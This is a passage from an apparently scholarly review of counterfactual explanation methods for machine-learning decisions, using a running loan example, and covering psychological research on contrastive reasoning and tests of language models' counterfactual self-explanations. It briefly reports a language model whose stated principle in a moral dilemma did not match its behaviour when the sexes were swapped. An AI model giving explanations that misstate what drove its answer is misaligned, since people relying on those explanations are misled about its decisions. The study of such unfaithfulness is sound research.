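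Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, using 500 inputs from each. Almost all the counterfactuals it returned were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten. By contrast, when they used random restarts to generate sets of ten on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records they used to model bail decisions, most of the results were duplicates or failed to change the decision. DiCE's sets were more diverse than those of the other methods in almost every comparison, but further from the query.

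A diverse set can still contain poor advice. One test input was an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, whom the model placed in the lower income class. One of her counterfactuals was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Another was a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. A third changed her education to professional school, her working week from 45 to 57 hours and her marital status to married. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the suggestion to marry to a correlation in the data. They propose filtering out counterfactuals that break known causal rules, such as one in which a person gains a degree but grows younger.

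### Reusing a pair of past cases

Keane and Smyth object that these searches alter values "blindly", without checking that real cases look like the result. Their alternative starts from the few good counterfactuals that a case base does contain. They call a pair of unlike cases that differ on at most two features an explanation case. Each pair has match features, on which the two cases agree, and difference features, on which they do not. The method has five steps:

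1. Among the explanation cases, find the pair whose member with the query's outcome is most similar to the query.
2. Make a new case. Take the match features from the query and the difference features from the pair's other member.
3. Ask the model to classify the new case. If its class differs from the query's, the new case is a good counterfactual.
4. If the class is the same, reject the new case.
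5. Go through the query's nearest neighbours in the other class, copying the difference features from each in turn, until the model's output changes. If none of them works, the method fails.

Applicants A and B from the loan example form an explanation case. The bank refused A (income 42, loan 20, 2 years) and approved B (income 40, loan 15, 2 years). They match on years and differ on income and loan size.

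Now suppose the bank refuses someone with an income of 36, a loan request of 22 and 3 years in the job, who scores 7. The nearest unlike neighbour, B, differs from this applicant on all three features. The method keeps the applicant's 3 years and copies the income of 40 and the loan of 15 from B. The new case (40, 15, 3) scores 25, so the model grants the loan. It changes only two features and is 1.8 away from the applicant, compared with 2.3 for B.

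The applicant does not need to raise their income, because a loan of 15 would give them a score of 21 at their current income. B's income was lower than A's, so income cannot explain why B got the loan and A did not. Keane and Smyth reason that the difference features together must account for the change of class. This is true of A and B, but one of the two features may contribute nothing.

The fifth step helps when copying from the first pair is not enough. An applicant with an income of 30, a loan request of 22 and no time in the job scores −14. Copying from B gives (40, 15, 0), which scores 10, still a refusal. The next granted case is C, with an income of 55 and a loan of 20. Copying C's income and loan gives (55, 20, 0), which scores exactly 15.

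Keane and Smyth tested the method on five datasets, holding back a tenth of the cases at a time as queries. With a matching tolerance of 1–2%, on average about 11% of the cases already had a good counterfactual in the data. The first three steps raised this to just over 40%, and all five steps raised it to almost 94%. In a wine dataset with 6,400 cases, the method raised the share from 6% to almost 90% using only 559 explanation cases.

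The new counterfactuals were not always close to their queries. Keane and Smyth divided each counterfactual's distance from its query by the average distance between the real cases and their good counterfactuals. After the first three steps, this ratio averaged about 1.2, and it reached about 1.55 on the liver data. Counterfactuals from the fifth step averaged about 1.1. When both routes produced a counterfactual and the system kept the closer one, the ratio fell below 1 in all five datasets. The fifth step is therefore worth running even when an earlier step has succeeded.

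*A Few Good Counterfactuals*, by the same two researchers, extends the method by reusing many explanation cases instead of one. For example, a refused applicant near A could learn from A's pairing with C as well as with B. On ten datasets, this nearly doubled the share of queries with a good counterfactual, to over 80% in every dataset, and cut the relative distance to about a third. The test was also stricter, because a new case had to fall in the same class as the real case that supplied its values, whereas the original method accepted any change of class.

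The paper calls counterfactuals of this kind endogenous, because every value in them occurs in some real case. Exogenous counterfactuals may contain values that never occur, such as a house with 2.32 bedrooms. The combination of values in an endogenous counterfactual can still be unrealistic. For example, perhaps nobody has both B's loan and the query's employment record.

### Moving towards the nearest unlike neighbour

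Keane and Smyth's method can fail because it never changes more than two features. DisCERN and NICE have no such limit. Both start from the query and copy values from its nearest unlike neighbour, one feature at a time, until the model's output changes. Copying every value would reproduce the neighbour, which the model already puts in a different class, so both methods always find a counterfactual if the data contain a suitable neighbour.

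The two methods differ in how they choose the next feature. Wiratunga and colleagues' DisCERN uses LIME or SHAP to score the features once, at the start, and then copies the features in order of score. The scores can describe either the query or the neighbour, and this choice can change how many features DisCERN has to copy.

Copying features in a fixed order can add unnecessary changes, because the neighbour's value for an important feature can move the case further from the desired outcome. For example, the applicant with an income of 36, a loan request of 22 and 3 years in the job has a neighbour, B, with 2 years in the job. If years came first, DisCERN would start by reducing them to 2, which lowers the score from 7 to 2. Copying B's loan request would then raise the score to 16 and end the search, but the explanation would still include the unnecessary reduction in years.

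At each step, NICE, a method by Brughmans and colleagues, tries changing every remaining feature and keeps the change with the highest reward. Its sparsity version picks the feature that moves the model's score furthest towards the other class. For this applicant, copying B's income would raise the score to 11, copying the loan would raise it to 21, and copying the years would lower it to 2, so NICE copies the loan and stops.

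The table compares the methods on this applicant. Several solutions tie in Wachter and colleagues' search, and the table shows the one that changes only the loan.

| Method | Income | Loan | Years | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour (B) | 40 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Keane and Smyth, using A and B | 40 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| NICE, sparsity version | 36 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
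| Wachter and colleagues | 36 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |

In NICE's counterfactual, the applicant asks for 15, although 18 would be enough. NICE can only copy values from the nearest unlike neighbour, so its counterfactuals often go further past the decision boundary than necessary.

NICE has three other versions. The simplest version returns the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged. Another favours proximity by dividing the gain in score by the distance added. The third favours plausibility by using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses cases and then tries to reconstruct them. The network reconstructs unfamiliar combinations badly, so a large error suggests that a case does not resemble the data.

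Brughmans and colleagues compared NICE with six other methods on 40 two-class datasets. They trained a neural network and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each dataset and used each method to explain 200 decisions per model. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Decisions explained, neural network | Decisions explained, random forest | Average time, neural network |
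|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, sparsity version | 100% | 100% | 0.015 seconds |
| DiCE | 70.1% | 63.3% | 131 seconds |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 62.7% | 48.3% | 0.026 seconds |

The timing comparison puts DiCE at a disadvantage. Its optimizer normally uses gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in each feature. Brughmans and colleagues ran it without them to make it comparable with methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs. The lack of gradients may also help explain why DiCE found fewer counterfactuals than in its designers' own tests.

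The result for Keane and Smyth's method is far below the 94% they reported. Brughmans and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, and details such as the matching tolerance may matter. The number of classes is another likely reason. Some of Keane and Smyth's datasets had seven or eight classes, and a new case counted as a success if it fell in any class but the query's, whereas a two-class dataset has only one other class.

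NICE's sparsity version ranked first for sparsity and was among the best for proximity. These rankings put a method last whenever it found no counterfactual, so NICE ranked well partly because it always found one. The unchanged neighbour did better on plausibility and most often remained a counterfactual when the researchers switched models. Of the unchanged neighbours that were counterfactuals for the neural network, 94.3% were also counterfactuals for the random forest, compared with 68.3% of the sparsity version's counterfactuals. When the researchers switched from the random forest to the neural network, the figures were 80.9% and 64.4%. Sparser advice to a loan applicant is therefore more likely to stop working when the bank replaces its model.

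### Newer methods

Researchers still compare new methods with older ones. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for example, includes DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' search method in its comparisons on 21 datasets. Several recent methods, however, combine real cases with a search for the decision boundary.

*Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) takes many pairs of points from opposite classes and repeatedly halves the gap within each pair, keeping the half in which the class changes. Each pair yields a point almost exactly on the decision boundary, and the method returns the one nearest to the query.

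The first midpoint between applicants A and B is an income of 41 and a loan of 17.5. It scores 16, so the decision must change between A and that midpoint. The search ends near an income of 41.25 and a loan of 18.13. This point is 0.5 from the original loan applicant, the same distance as the three tied counterfactuals. It avoids B's overshoot, but its values don't belong to a real applicant.

In *RealAC*, Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026) focus on keeping combinations of feature values realistic, rather than individual values. For example, a health app should not suggest more steps without also increasing the distance walked. Their method trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals in which pairs of features depend on each other about as strongly as in the original data. Users can also freeze features that they cannot or do not want to change. On three synthetic and two real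 datasets, RealAC scored higher for realism than the other methods tested, including NICE and DiCE. One of the measures was the researchers' own score for how well a method preserves these dependencies, which is close to what RealAC is trained to do.

### Close to the query or close to the data

The trade-off between proximity and plausibility is easiest to see in a time series, a sequence of measurements in which each point is a feature. Delaney and colleagues give the example of an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity in the brain. The nearest unlike neighbour was a real recording, but it was 38.29 away from the query and looked very different. Wachter and colleagues' search method produced a synthetic signal only 3.88 away, about a tenth of the distance, that differed from the query at fewer points. But the synthetic signal contained a sudden spike, and a statistical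 test for unusual data placed it outside the range of the real recordings.

Delaney and colleagues' Native Guide method finds the nearest unlike neighbour and copies into the query only the stretch of its signal that most affects the classifier's output. NICE does much the same with the columns of a table.

*Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025) presents CONFETTI, a related method for recordings with several channels. It accepts a neighbour only if the model classifies it with enough confidence. It then copies a stretch of two time steps from the neighbour into the query, and tries longer stretches until the model predicts the new class with enough confidence. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, refines the result. CONFETTI returns nothing if no neighbour passes the confidence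 test, so it doesn't guarantee a counterfactual as NICE does, but its changes of class are more secure.

*What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of counterfactuals for time series, finds that methods of this kind tend to produce plausible changes that practitioners can check against known examples. It also warns that they favour patterns common in the data and may miss rare but valid counterfactuals.

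## Do counterfactuals describe a model better than similar cases do?

Supporters of counterfactuals argue that they are easy to generate, and also expect them to describe how the model behaves near the query. The table compares four parts of the second claim with what a nearest like neighbour (NLN) offers.

| A counterfactual is said to | A nearest like neighbour offers |
|---|---|
| need only query access: the ability to give the model inputs and see its outputs | a precedent, but only if the system has a case base |
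| locate the decision boundary near the query | evidence that similar inputs have led to the same outcome before |
| name the features that matter | a list of shared features, without showing which ones did the work |
| point to an action | at most a warning that some change would not be enough |

The loan applicant from the earlier sections (income 40, loan 20, 2 years in the job) can infer from his NLN, A, that earning another £2,000 a year would probably not have helped. If several more refusals were equally close to his case, he could also infer that the decision is based on plenty of similar data.

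The first row of the table favours only synthetic counterfactuals, because finding a nearest unlike neighbour (NUN) also takes a case base.

### Counterfactuals with no real cases behind them

Querying a model is enough to check whether a candidate changes its output, but it gives no information about the training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) warn in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that a method without this information can produce misleading counterfactuals when the classifier overfits its training data or generalizes too far beyond it.

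Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a neural network that reproduces every past decision but has a pocket of approvals. Around a loan of 20 and two years in the job, it approves incomes between 43 and 44, refuses those between 44 and 45, and approves again from 45. No past applicant falls in the pocket, and refusals surround it. The nearest counterfactual for the applicant is now an income of 43. The model would approve him at that income, but if he gets a raise to 44.5, the bank will refuse him again.

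In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019), the same group calls such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the new class without crossing the decision boundary. Any path from the pocket to a real approval, such as B or C, runs through refusals. The group developed a procedure to assess the risk of unjustified counterfactuals and found that post-hoc methods are subject to it. They conclude that no existing post-hoc method is faithful enough to both the classifier and the real data, and that using training cases still seems necessary.

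Using native counterfactuals is one way to avoid unjustified ones. A nearest unlike neighbour (NUN) that the model classifies correctly is always justified, because it is a real case of the new class. A system can also start at the NUN, move towards the query and stop just before the model's output first changes. The resulting counterfactual is closer to the query than the NUN is, and is still connected to the NUN.

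Justification is a weak guarantee, however. If the case base contains E, the doubtful approval at an income of 41, an overfitted model may create a pocket of approvals just around E, and every counterfactual in that pocket is justified because it connects to E. The test's value also depends on who wants the explanation. An applicant needs to avoid an isolated pocket, but an engineer checking the bank's model would want to find it, and a search for like cases would not reveal it.

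A similar problem arises with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a model misclassify them. Searching for one is almost the same as searching for a counterfactual, because both involve finding the smallest change that alters the output. If closing the top of a "4" makes the model classify it as a "9", a person can see why the class changed. But if a few faint dots have the same effect, a person still sees a "4". A counterfactual made of such dots describes the model's behaviour correctly but explains little about how the model normally tells the digits apart.

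Requiring a path to real data may not remove adversarial examples. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* reports early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples also count as justified. The plausibility checks from the previous section, such as comparing a candidate with an autoencoder's reconstruction, address the problem more directly, but they require training data, so query access to the model is no longer enough.

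### When the input or the model changes

The closer a counterfactual is to the decision boundary, the more easily a change to the model can invalidate it. The bank's rule grants a loan at a score of 15 or more, and the applicant could reach exactly 15 by asking for 17.5 instead of 20. If the bank raises the threshold to 16 before he reapplies, it will refuse him. B, who borrowed 15 and scores 20, would still be approved, and A would still be refused. This fits the tests of NICE, in which unchanged neighbours more often stayed valid after a switch of model than sparser counterfactuals did.

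The obvious solution is to require a safety margin. A counterfactual with a score of 20 remains valid under a much larger change of threshold, but the applicant has to reduce the loan by another £2,500.

A small change to the input can also produce a very different counterfactual. The bank refuses an applicant with an income of 52, a loan request of 25 and two years in the job. Her NUN is B, at a distance of 3.2, while C is at 3.3. If her income were 53, the distances would swap and C would be the NUN. A pay rise of £1,000 would therefore change the explanation from "someone with your years in the job got a smaller loan" to "someone with six years in the job got 20". Her NLN is A at either income. A small change can also replace the NLN, but this matters less when the old and new cases support the same verdict and neither serves as advice.

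Zhu and colleagues propose choosing the kind of explanation according to the model's uncertainty. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is high where cases of different classes mix, from epistemic uncertainty, which is high where the model has too little data. Their system works as follows:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, it withholds the explanation.
- If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it presents a NUN, because an unlike case is probably close by.
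- If both are low, it presents a feature attribution, which tends to be steadier where the classes are well separated.

Their experiments support the reasoning behind the last two rules. But for NUNs they measured only the distance from the query and didn't test whether a slightly different query would get the same NUN. They also selected the NUN by its recorded outcome, which is most likely to differ from the model's prediction where classes mix.

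### Which features did the work?

A resembles the applicant in income, loan and years, so comparing them does not show which of the three led to the refusals. A counterfactual that changes a single feature gives part of the answer. If a loan of 17.5 would flip the decision, the size of the loan matters. But this counterfactual leaves out income and years, which the three-way tie showed matter just as much here.

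Different methods can therefore identify different features for the same decision. This is less serious than a disagreement between two feature attributions, because several counterfactuals can all be true. But whoever chooses among them can avoid mentioning a particular feature. A bank, for example, could give an applicant a true counterfactual that leaves that feature unchanged. Showing several counterfactuals helps if they are diverse enough that at least one changes the feature. Like cases do not solve the problem, since the bank could also choose which similar refusals to show.

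Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, treat the question formally. They study classifiers that let the k nearest stored cases vote on the class. For these models, the like neighbours are more than precedents, because their votes produced the output. Barceló and colleagues nevertheless argue that showing them can be impractical when each case has hundreds of features of unknown importance. They define two explanations in terms of features instead, for a classifier f and a query x:

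- An abductive explanation is a set of features that is enough to guarantee the outcome. Every possible input y that has the same values as x for those features satisfies f(y) = f(x).
- A counterfactual explanation is an input y with f(y) ≠ f(x), preferably close to x.

In one example from the literature, a model has three yes/no features. The outcome is positive only if the third feature is "yes" and at least one of the other two is "yes". An input with three "no" values has two minimal abductive explanations. The "no" for the third feature guarantees a negative outcome by itself, and so do the first two "no" values together. A counterfactual has to break both guarantees, so it must change the third feature and one of the others.

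In general, a set of changes can flip the outcome only if it includes at least one feature from every abductive explanation. This also explains the tie in the loan example, where no one or two features guarantee the refusal, because a large enough change in a remaining feature would secure the loan. The only abductive explanation consists of all three features, so changing any one of them can be enough.

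A like case is evidence for an abductive explanation, but it cannot establish one, because an abductive explanation has to hold for every possible applicant who shares the features in the explanation. If A and the applicant have the same loan and years in the job, and the bank refused both, those two features might be sufficient for refusal. But someone with the same loan of 20 and two years in the job would be accepted with C's income of 55, so the two features are not sufficient.

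#### A 4 that becomes a 9

Barceló and colleagues illustrate counterfactuals with handwritten digits. Their classifier stores images of fours and nines, each made of 784 black or white pixels, and gives a new image the class of its nearest stored image. It correctly classifies one test image as a four. The closest counterfactual differs from that image in 13 pixels and is classified as a nine. These pixels correspond to structural differences between the two digits.

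The pixels are meaningful partly because this classifier measures the distance between two images by counting the pixels on which they differ. Changing a pixel on which the stored "4" and the stored "9" agree changes the test image's distance to both by the same amount, so it cannot help switch the class. Changing a pixel on which they differ can move the image one step closer to the "9" and one step further from the "4". The smallest change that switches the class therefore uses the differences between real digits, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network.

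Here the counterfactual is more informative than the nearest "4". The nearest "4" shows that the classifier compared the test image with a sensible example, but it doesn't show which of the 784 pixels mattered most.

#### How hard the explanations are to compute

The closest counterfactual may be difficult to find even for this simple kind of classifier. The table summarizes Barceló and colleagues' results for a fixed, odd number of voting neighbours, k. "Tractable" means that the computing time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. "Hard" means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

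| Distance | Closest counterfactual | Abductive explanation with nothing superfluous | Smallest abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, numerical features | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| Sum of the gaps, numerical features | Hard | Tractable for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | Hard |
| Number of differing features, yes/no features | Hard | Tractable for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | Hard |

Euclidean distance is easier because the points equally far from two stored cases form a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. These surfaces divide the space into regions with flat sides, and standard optimization methods can find the nearest point of each region. Under the other distances, the surfaces bend. Even with Euclidean distance, computing time rises steeply as k grows.

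The sum of the gaps, which many counterfactual methods use, is thus one of the hard distances. The NLN and the NUN are easy to find under any of these distances. For a classifier with k = 1, the distance to the NUN is also an upper limit on the distance to the closest counterfactual.

Computing these explanations is hard in the worst case, but Barceló and colleagues used modern solvers to compute them for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases in under two minutes.

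### From a changed feature to an action

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object in *The Hidden Assumptions behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that changing a model's feature may not correspond to anything a person can do. An income of 45 instead of 40 is a different row in the bank's data, but to earn it the applicant has to ask for a raise, work longer hours or find another job, and each of these may change other features too.

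Suppose he finds a job that pays 45. His years in the job fall from 2 to 0, so his score drops from 10 to 45 − 40 + 0 = 5. He has followed the explanation and is now further from a loan. In a new job, he would need an income of 55 to get one. If he instead stays where he is for another year and gets a raise of 1, his score becomes 41 − 40 + 15 = 16, and the bank grants the loan.

The fault lies in the clause "with everything else the same", which is standard in counterfactual explanations. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), propose looking for the smallest intervention instead of the nearest point. Their approach uses a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. The system simulates an action by using the equations to calculate its effects on the other features, then runs the classifier on the result. Such a system would rule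 out the new job at 45.

The difficulty is that somebody has to know the causal model. A method can learn from data that people with more years in a job tend to earn more, as RealAC does, but this correlation does not show what happens to a person who changes jobs. A real unlike case avoids impossible combinations of features because it describes an actual person, but it does not show that the applicant can reach the same position from his current one.

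#### A true reason that does not help

An explanation can also fail by leaving something out. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A language model that received the rules and the application explained that the family's assets were too high. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still be refused because of the home.

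The two facts are separate abductive explanations, so a useful answer has to address both. Arunkumar V tested whether changing the features an explanation cites could reverse the decision, using seven sets of rules from access control and benefit eligibility. In six of them, for at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons, changing the features cited by any one correct reason could not reverse the decision. In the seventh, the reasons shared a feature, and changing that feature could reverse it.

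Of the 20 language models tested, the strongest passed the test on 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons, and the smallest passed on 23% to 70%. When a refusal had four or more separate reasons, the strongest models averaged 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped nearly all the models that had much room to improve, but asking three of the smaller models what the person should change did not help.

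The test is lenient because an explanation passes if any change to the features it cites would lead to an approval, even a change it doesn't suggest. When Arunkumar V applied the exact changes that the three smaller models recommended, only 17% to 21% of their explanations led to an approval.

A complete counterfactual case cannot lead to the mistake in the housing example, because any family the rules admit must satisfy all of them. A like case could mislead or help, depending on which one the system retrieves. Another refused family with high assets and no home would seem to confirm that assets were the problem, while a refused family with low assets and a home would show the applicants that reducing their assets would not be enough.

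Some decisions have no counterfactual that a person could act on. Three of the rule systems determine eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In 45% to 86% of their refusals that had several reasons, nothing the applicant could reasonably change would reverse the decision. These percentages give every possible combination of features equal weight, so they are not rates among real applicants.

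### Can language models find their own counterfactuals?

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. This requires no case base or search algorithm, but the model has to predict its own response to an input it has not yet received. Researchers check the prediction by giving the model the altered input, usually in a new conversation.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open models to revise problems so that the models' own answers would change to a given target. One model correctly calculated that a parcel weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed an initial weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26. On mathematics problems, most of the models reached the target less than 10% of the time. They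 did much better when the earlier conversation remained visible, although it should not have affected the calculation.

A model can change the answer more easily if it can alter the input by any amount. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. They collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of features, so they knew its exact decision boundary and which counterfactual was closest.

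When the researchers asked for any counterfactual, the models nearly always produced one that changed their own answer, but they altered the input more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, yet its house-price counterfactuals were, on average, further from the original house than necessary by 42% of the dataset's whole span. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often changed too little. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the data, the models found the closest counterfactual 15% of the time, up from 3%.

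o3 made no mistakes when asked which of several cases was closest, so arithmetic errors don't explain the failure, at least for the stronger models. An unstable decision boundary doesn't explain it either, since 91% of one model's failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The researchers also read 30 samples of one model's written reasoning. In those samples, the model never tried to predict its own answer and wrote as if some other system had made the decision.

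Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report a more encouraging trend. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own predictions would change. Larger models succeeded far more often, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate. But they measured how much of the text stayed the same, not how close each edit was to the smallest one that would work. When they told the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and matched human judgements of the evidence better, but changed the prediction less often. This is much the same trade-off as with o3.

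Medical questions were harder. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models for a minimal, plausible change to a patient's case that would make a different answer correct. The models succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts (25%). For example, one model raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose of heparin, a blood thinner, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In a failed attempt, a model changed a man with a bowel disease into a woman, but the answer stayed the same.

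The best model answered 87% of the original questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals for only 63%. However, the researchers set the target as the first answer option that differed from the model's own, and some of these targets may have been impossible to reach with a small change. Another language model judged plausibility, usually GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the six models tested.

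None of these four experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Such models did well in Arunkumar V's test, where they could read the rules, but no model can look up the rules behind its own answers.

#### Checking and training

A simple fix is to test each counterfactual and revise it if it fails. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a language model to propose edits that should change the output of a separate, smaller classifier. If an edit doesn't change the output, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that influenced it most, and revises the edit. The process stops at the first success, because further revision can undo it.

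On news articles, one language model's success rate rose from 42% with a single simple request to 98% with combined feedback. The similarity between the original and edited articles fell from 0.71 to 0.46, so the more reliable counterfactuals also required much larger edits. With feedback, the language model no longer has to predict where the boundary is, because it proposes candidates for a search, much like the optimizers in the previous section.

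Counterfactuals from such tests can be very informative. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that detects odd behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt and measures the effect. One model misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The misleading names had caused most of the mistakes. A similar prompt that led to the same error might well contain those names too, but nothing would identify them as the cause.

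Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training, and did nearly as well as a stronger model that read the same conversations. This task is easier than inventing a minimal counterfactual, because the model is given the edit.

Real neighbouring cases offer another way to test what a model writes about itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took questions about patients, employees and other people, and paired each with a real case that differed in at most two features. A second model predicted how the first would answer the neighbouring case, with and without the first model's explanation of its original answer. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

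gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Ordinary explanations carry some information about nearby decisions, even when a model cannot identify its closest counterfactual. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

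The two groups disagree on whether a model has special knowledge of itself. In the neighbouring-case test, models' own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on data about their own and each other's behaviour, each model predicted the other's reactions to edited prompts as well as the other model did.

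## Do counterfactuals suit the way people reason?

The psychological argument for counterfactuals is that they match how people already explain events to each other. It draws on the philosophical idea that explanations compare what happened with something that did not, and on psychological findings about how people imagine alternatives. Whether people learn more when a computer gives them a counterfactual is a separate question. Researchers have tested it by measuring how well people predict a system's decisions, how well they make their own decisions, and how much they like or trust the explanations.

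### Why this and not that?

In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question contains a hidden contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "why Adam and not Eve?" or "why the apple and not a pear?", and these need different answers. Peter Lipton developed this idea of contrastive explanation in 1990. He called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and argued that an explanation should cite a difference between the causes of the fact and what happened in the case of the foil.

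For example, the loan applicant from the earlier sections (income 40, loan 20, 2 years in the job) might ask why the bank refused him and not B. His income is part of the reason, since a higher income would have got him the loan. But B had the same income and asked for a loan of only 15, so the size of the loan explains why the bank treated them differently, and income does not.

The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this work to the attention of XAI researchers with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), a review of philosophy and psychology. Miller concludes that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and recommends that AI systems explain their decisions in those terms.

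His conclusion supports contrastive explanations in general, and counterfactuals are only one kind. "The bank refused you because you asked for more than 17.5" contrasts a refusal with an approval without using "if". A pair of past cases, one refused and one granted, makes the same contrast.

A contrastive explanation also needs the right foil. For a refused loan, the foil is obviously an approval. But if a heating system has turned itself down, its owner may have expected it to stay the same, go up or switch off. An explanation that uses the wrong foil won't help her.

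### Which alternatives come to mind

In *Norm Theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (1986) propose that people judge how normal an event is by comparing it with alternatives that the event itself brings to mind. These alternatives include both memories of similar experiences and counterfactuals that people construct on the spot.

People find it easier to imagine undoing something unusual than something routine. In one of Kahneman and Miller's examples, one man almost never gives lifts to hitchhikers and another often does. Each picks up a hitchhiker, who robs him. Most people expect the first man to feel more regret, presumably because they can easily imagine him driving past as usual. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two preregistered studies, with 684 people in total, that reproduced this result.

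Most of the algorithms described earlier do not account for how unusual a value is. The loan applicant had three equally close counterfactuals: a loan of 17.5, an income of 45 or three years in the job. Suppose most applicants earn about 40 and ask for about 20, but have been in their jobs for a decade. Norm theory suggests that people would first imagine the applicant with a longer employment record, since two years is the unusual value, whereas a distance formula ranks all three counterfactuals equally.

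One recent method does take unusualness into account. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) generates counterfactuals for smart homes, in which fixed rules control devices such as lamps and blinds. The software ranks a possible change higher if it undoes a state that is rare in the home's history or that began recently.

### Two possibilities at once

The psychologist Ruth Byrne suggests that a counterfactual might teach people more than a plain statement of the cause because it makes them think of two possibilities. To understand "If John had drunk three units, he would have been under the limit," a listener has to think of both the imagined case and the real one, in which John drank more and was over the limit. "John was over the limit because he drank five units" initially brings to mind only the real case.

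*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites an eye-tracking experiment that supports this theory. People who heard a causal statement looked at one picture, while people who heard a counterfactual looked at several. In other experiments, people drew some difficult inferences more readily from counterfactuals than from the corresponding factual statements.

Counterfactuals also encourage people to think about causes. Someone who hears "I would have got high marks if I had had extra time" becomes more likely to judge that the lack of time caused the low marks. This can be a drawback when counterfactuals are used to explain an AI's predictions. In one experiment, such explanations made people more likely to believe that the features the AI used were causes in the real world. This belief was unjustified because a model can rely on features that are only correlated with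 the outcome.

The causes people cite also depend on the question they are asked. People tend to explain a car crash by naming a strong cause, such as a drunk driver, but when asked how it could have been avoided, they tend to name a background condition, such as the victim's route home. A counterfactual can therefore be true and easy to imagine without identifying what most people would call the cause.

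Holding two possibilities in mind also takes more effort than holding one. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people who reflected on an imagined bad event produced twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. Counterfactual thinking comes naturally to people, but it is not their most common way of explaining events. Byrne herself cautions in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that some counterfactuals help people understand more than others.

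### From imagining to learning

None of this shows that people learn more from a counterfactual that someone else supplies. In everyday life, people mostly think up counterfactuals about themselves after something has gone wrong, and they use what they already know about causes. The user of an AI system receives a counterfactual that an algorithm has chosen with a distance formula, and she may know nothing about the model it concerns.

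People also find it hard to reason about a model's counterfactuals without help. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted a system's recommendation from its inputs, and judged whether the recommendation would change if one input changed. People were slower and less accurate on the second task, and found it more difficult.

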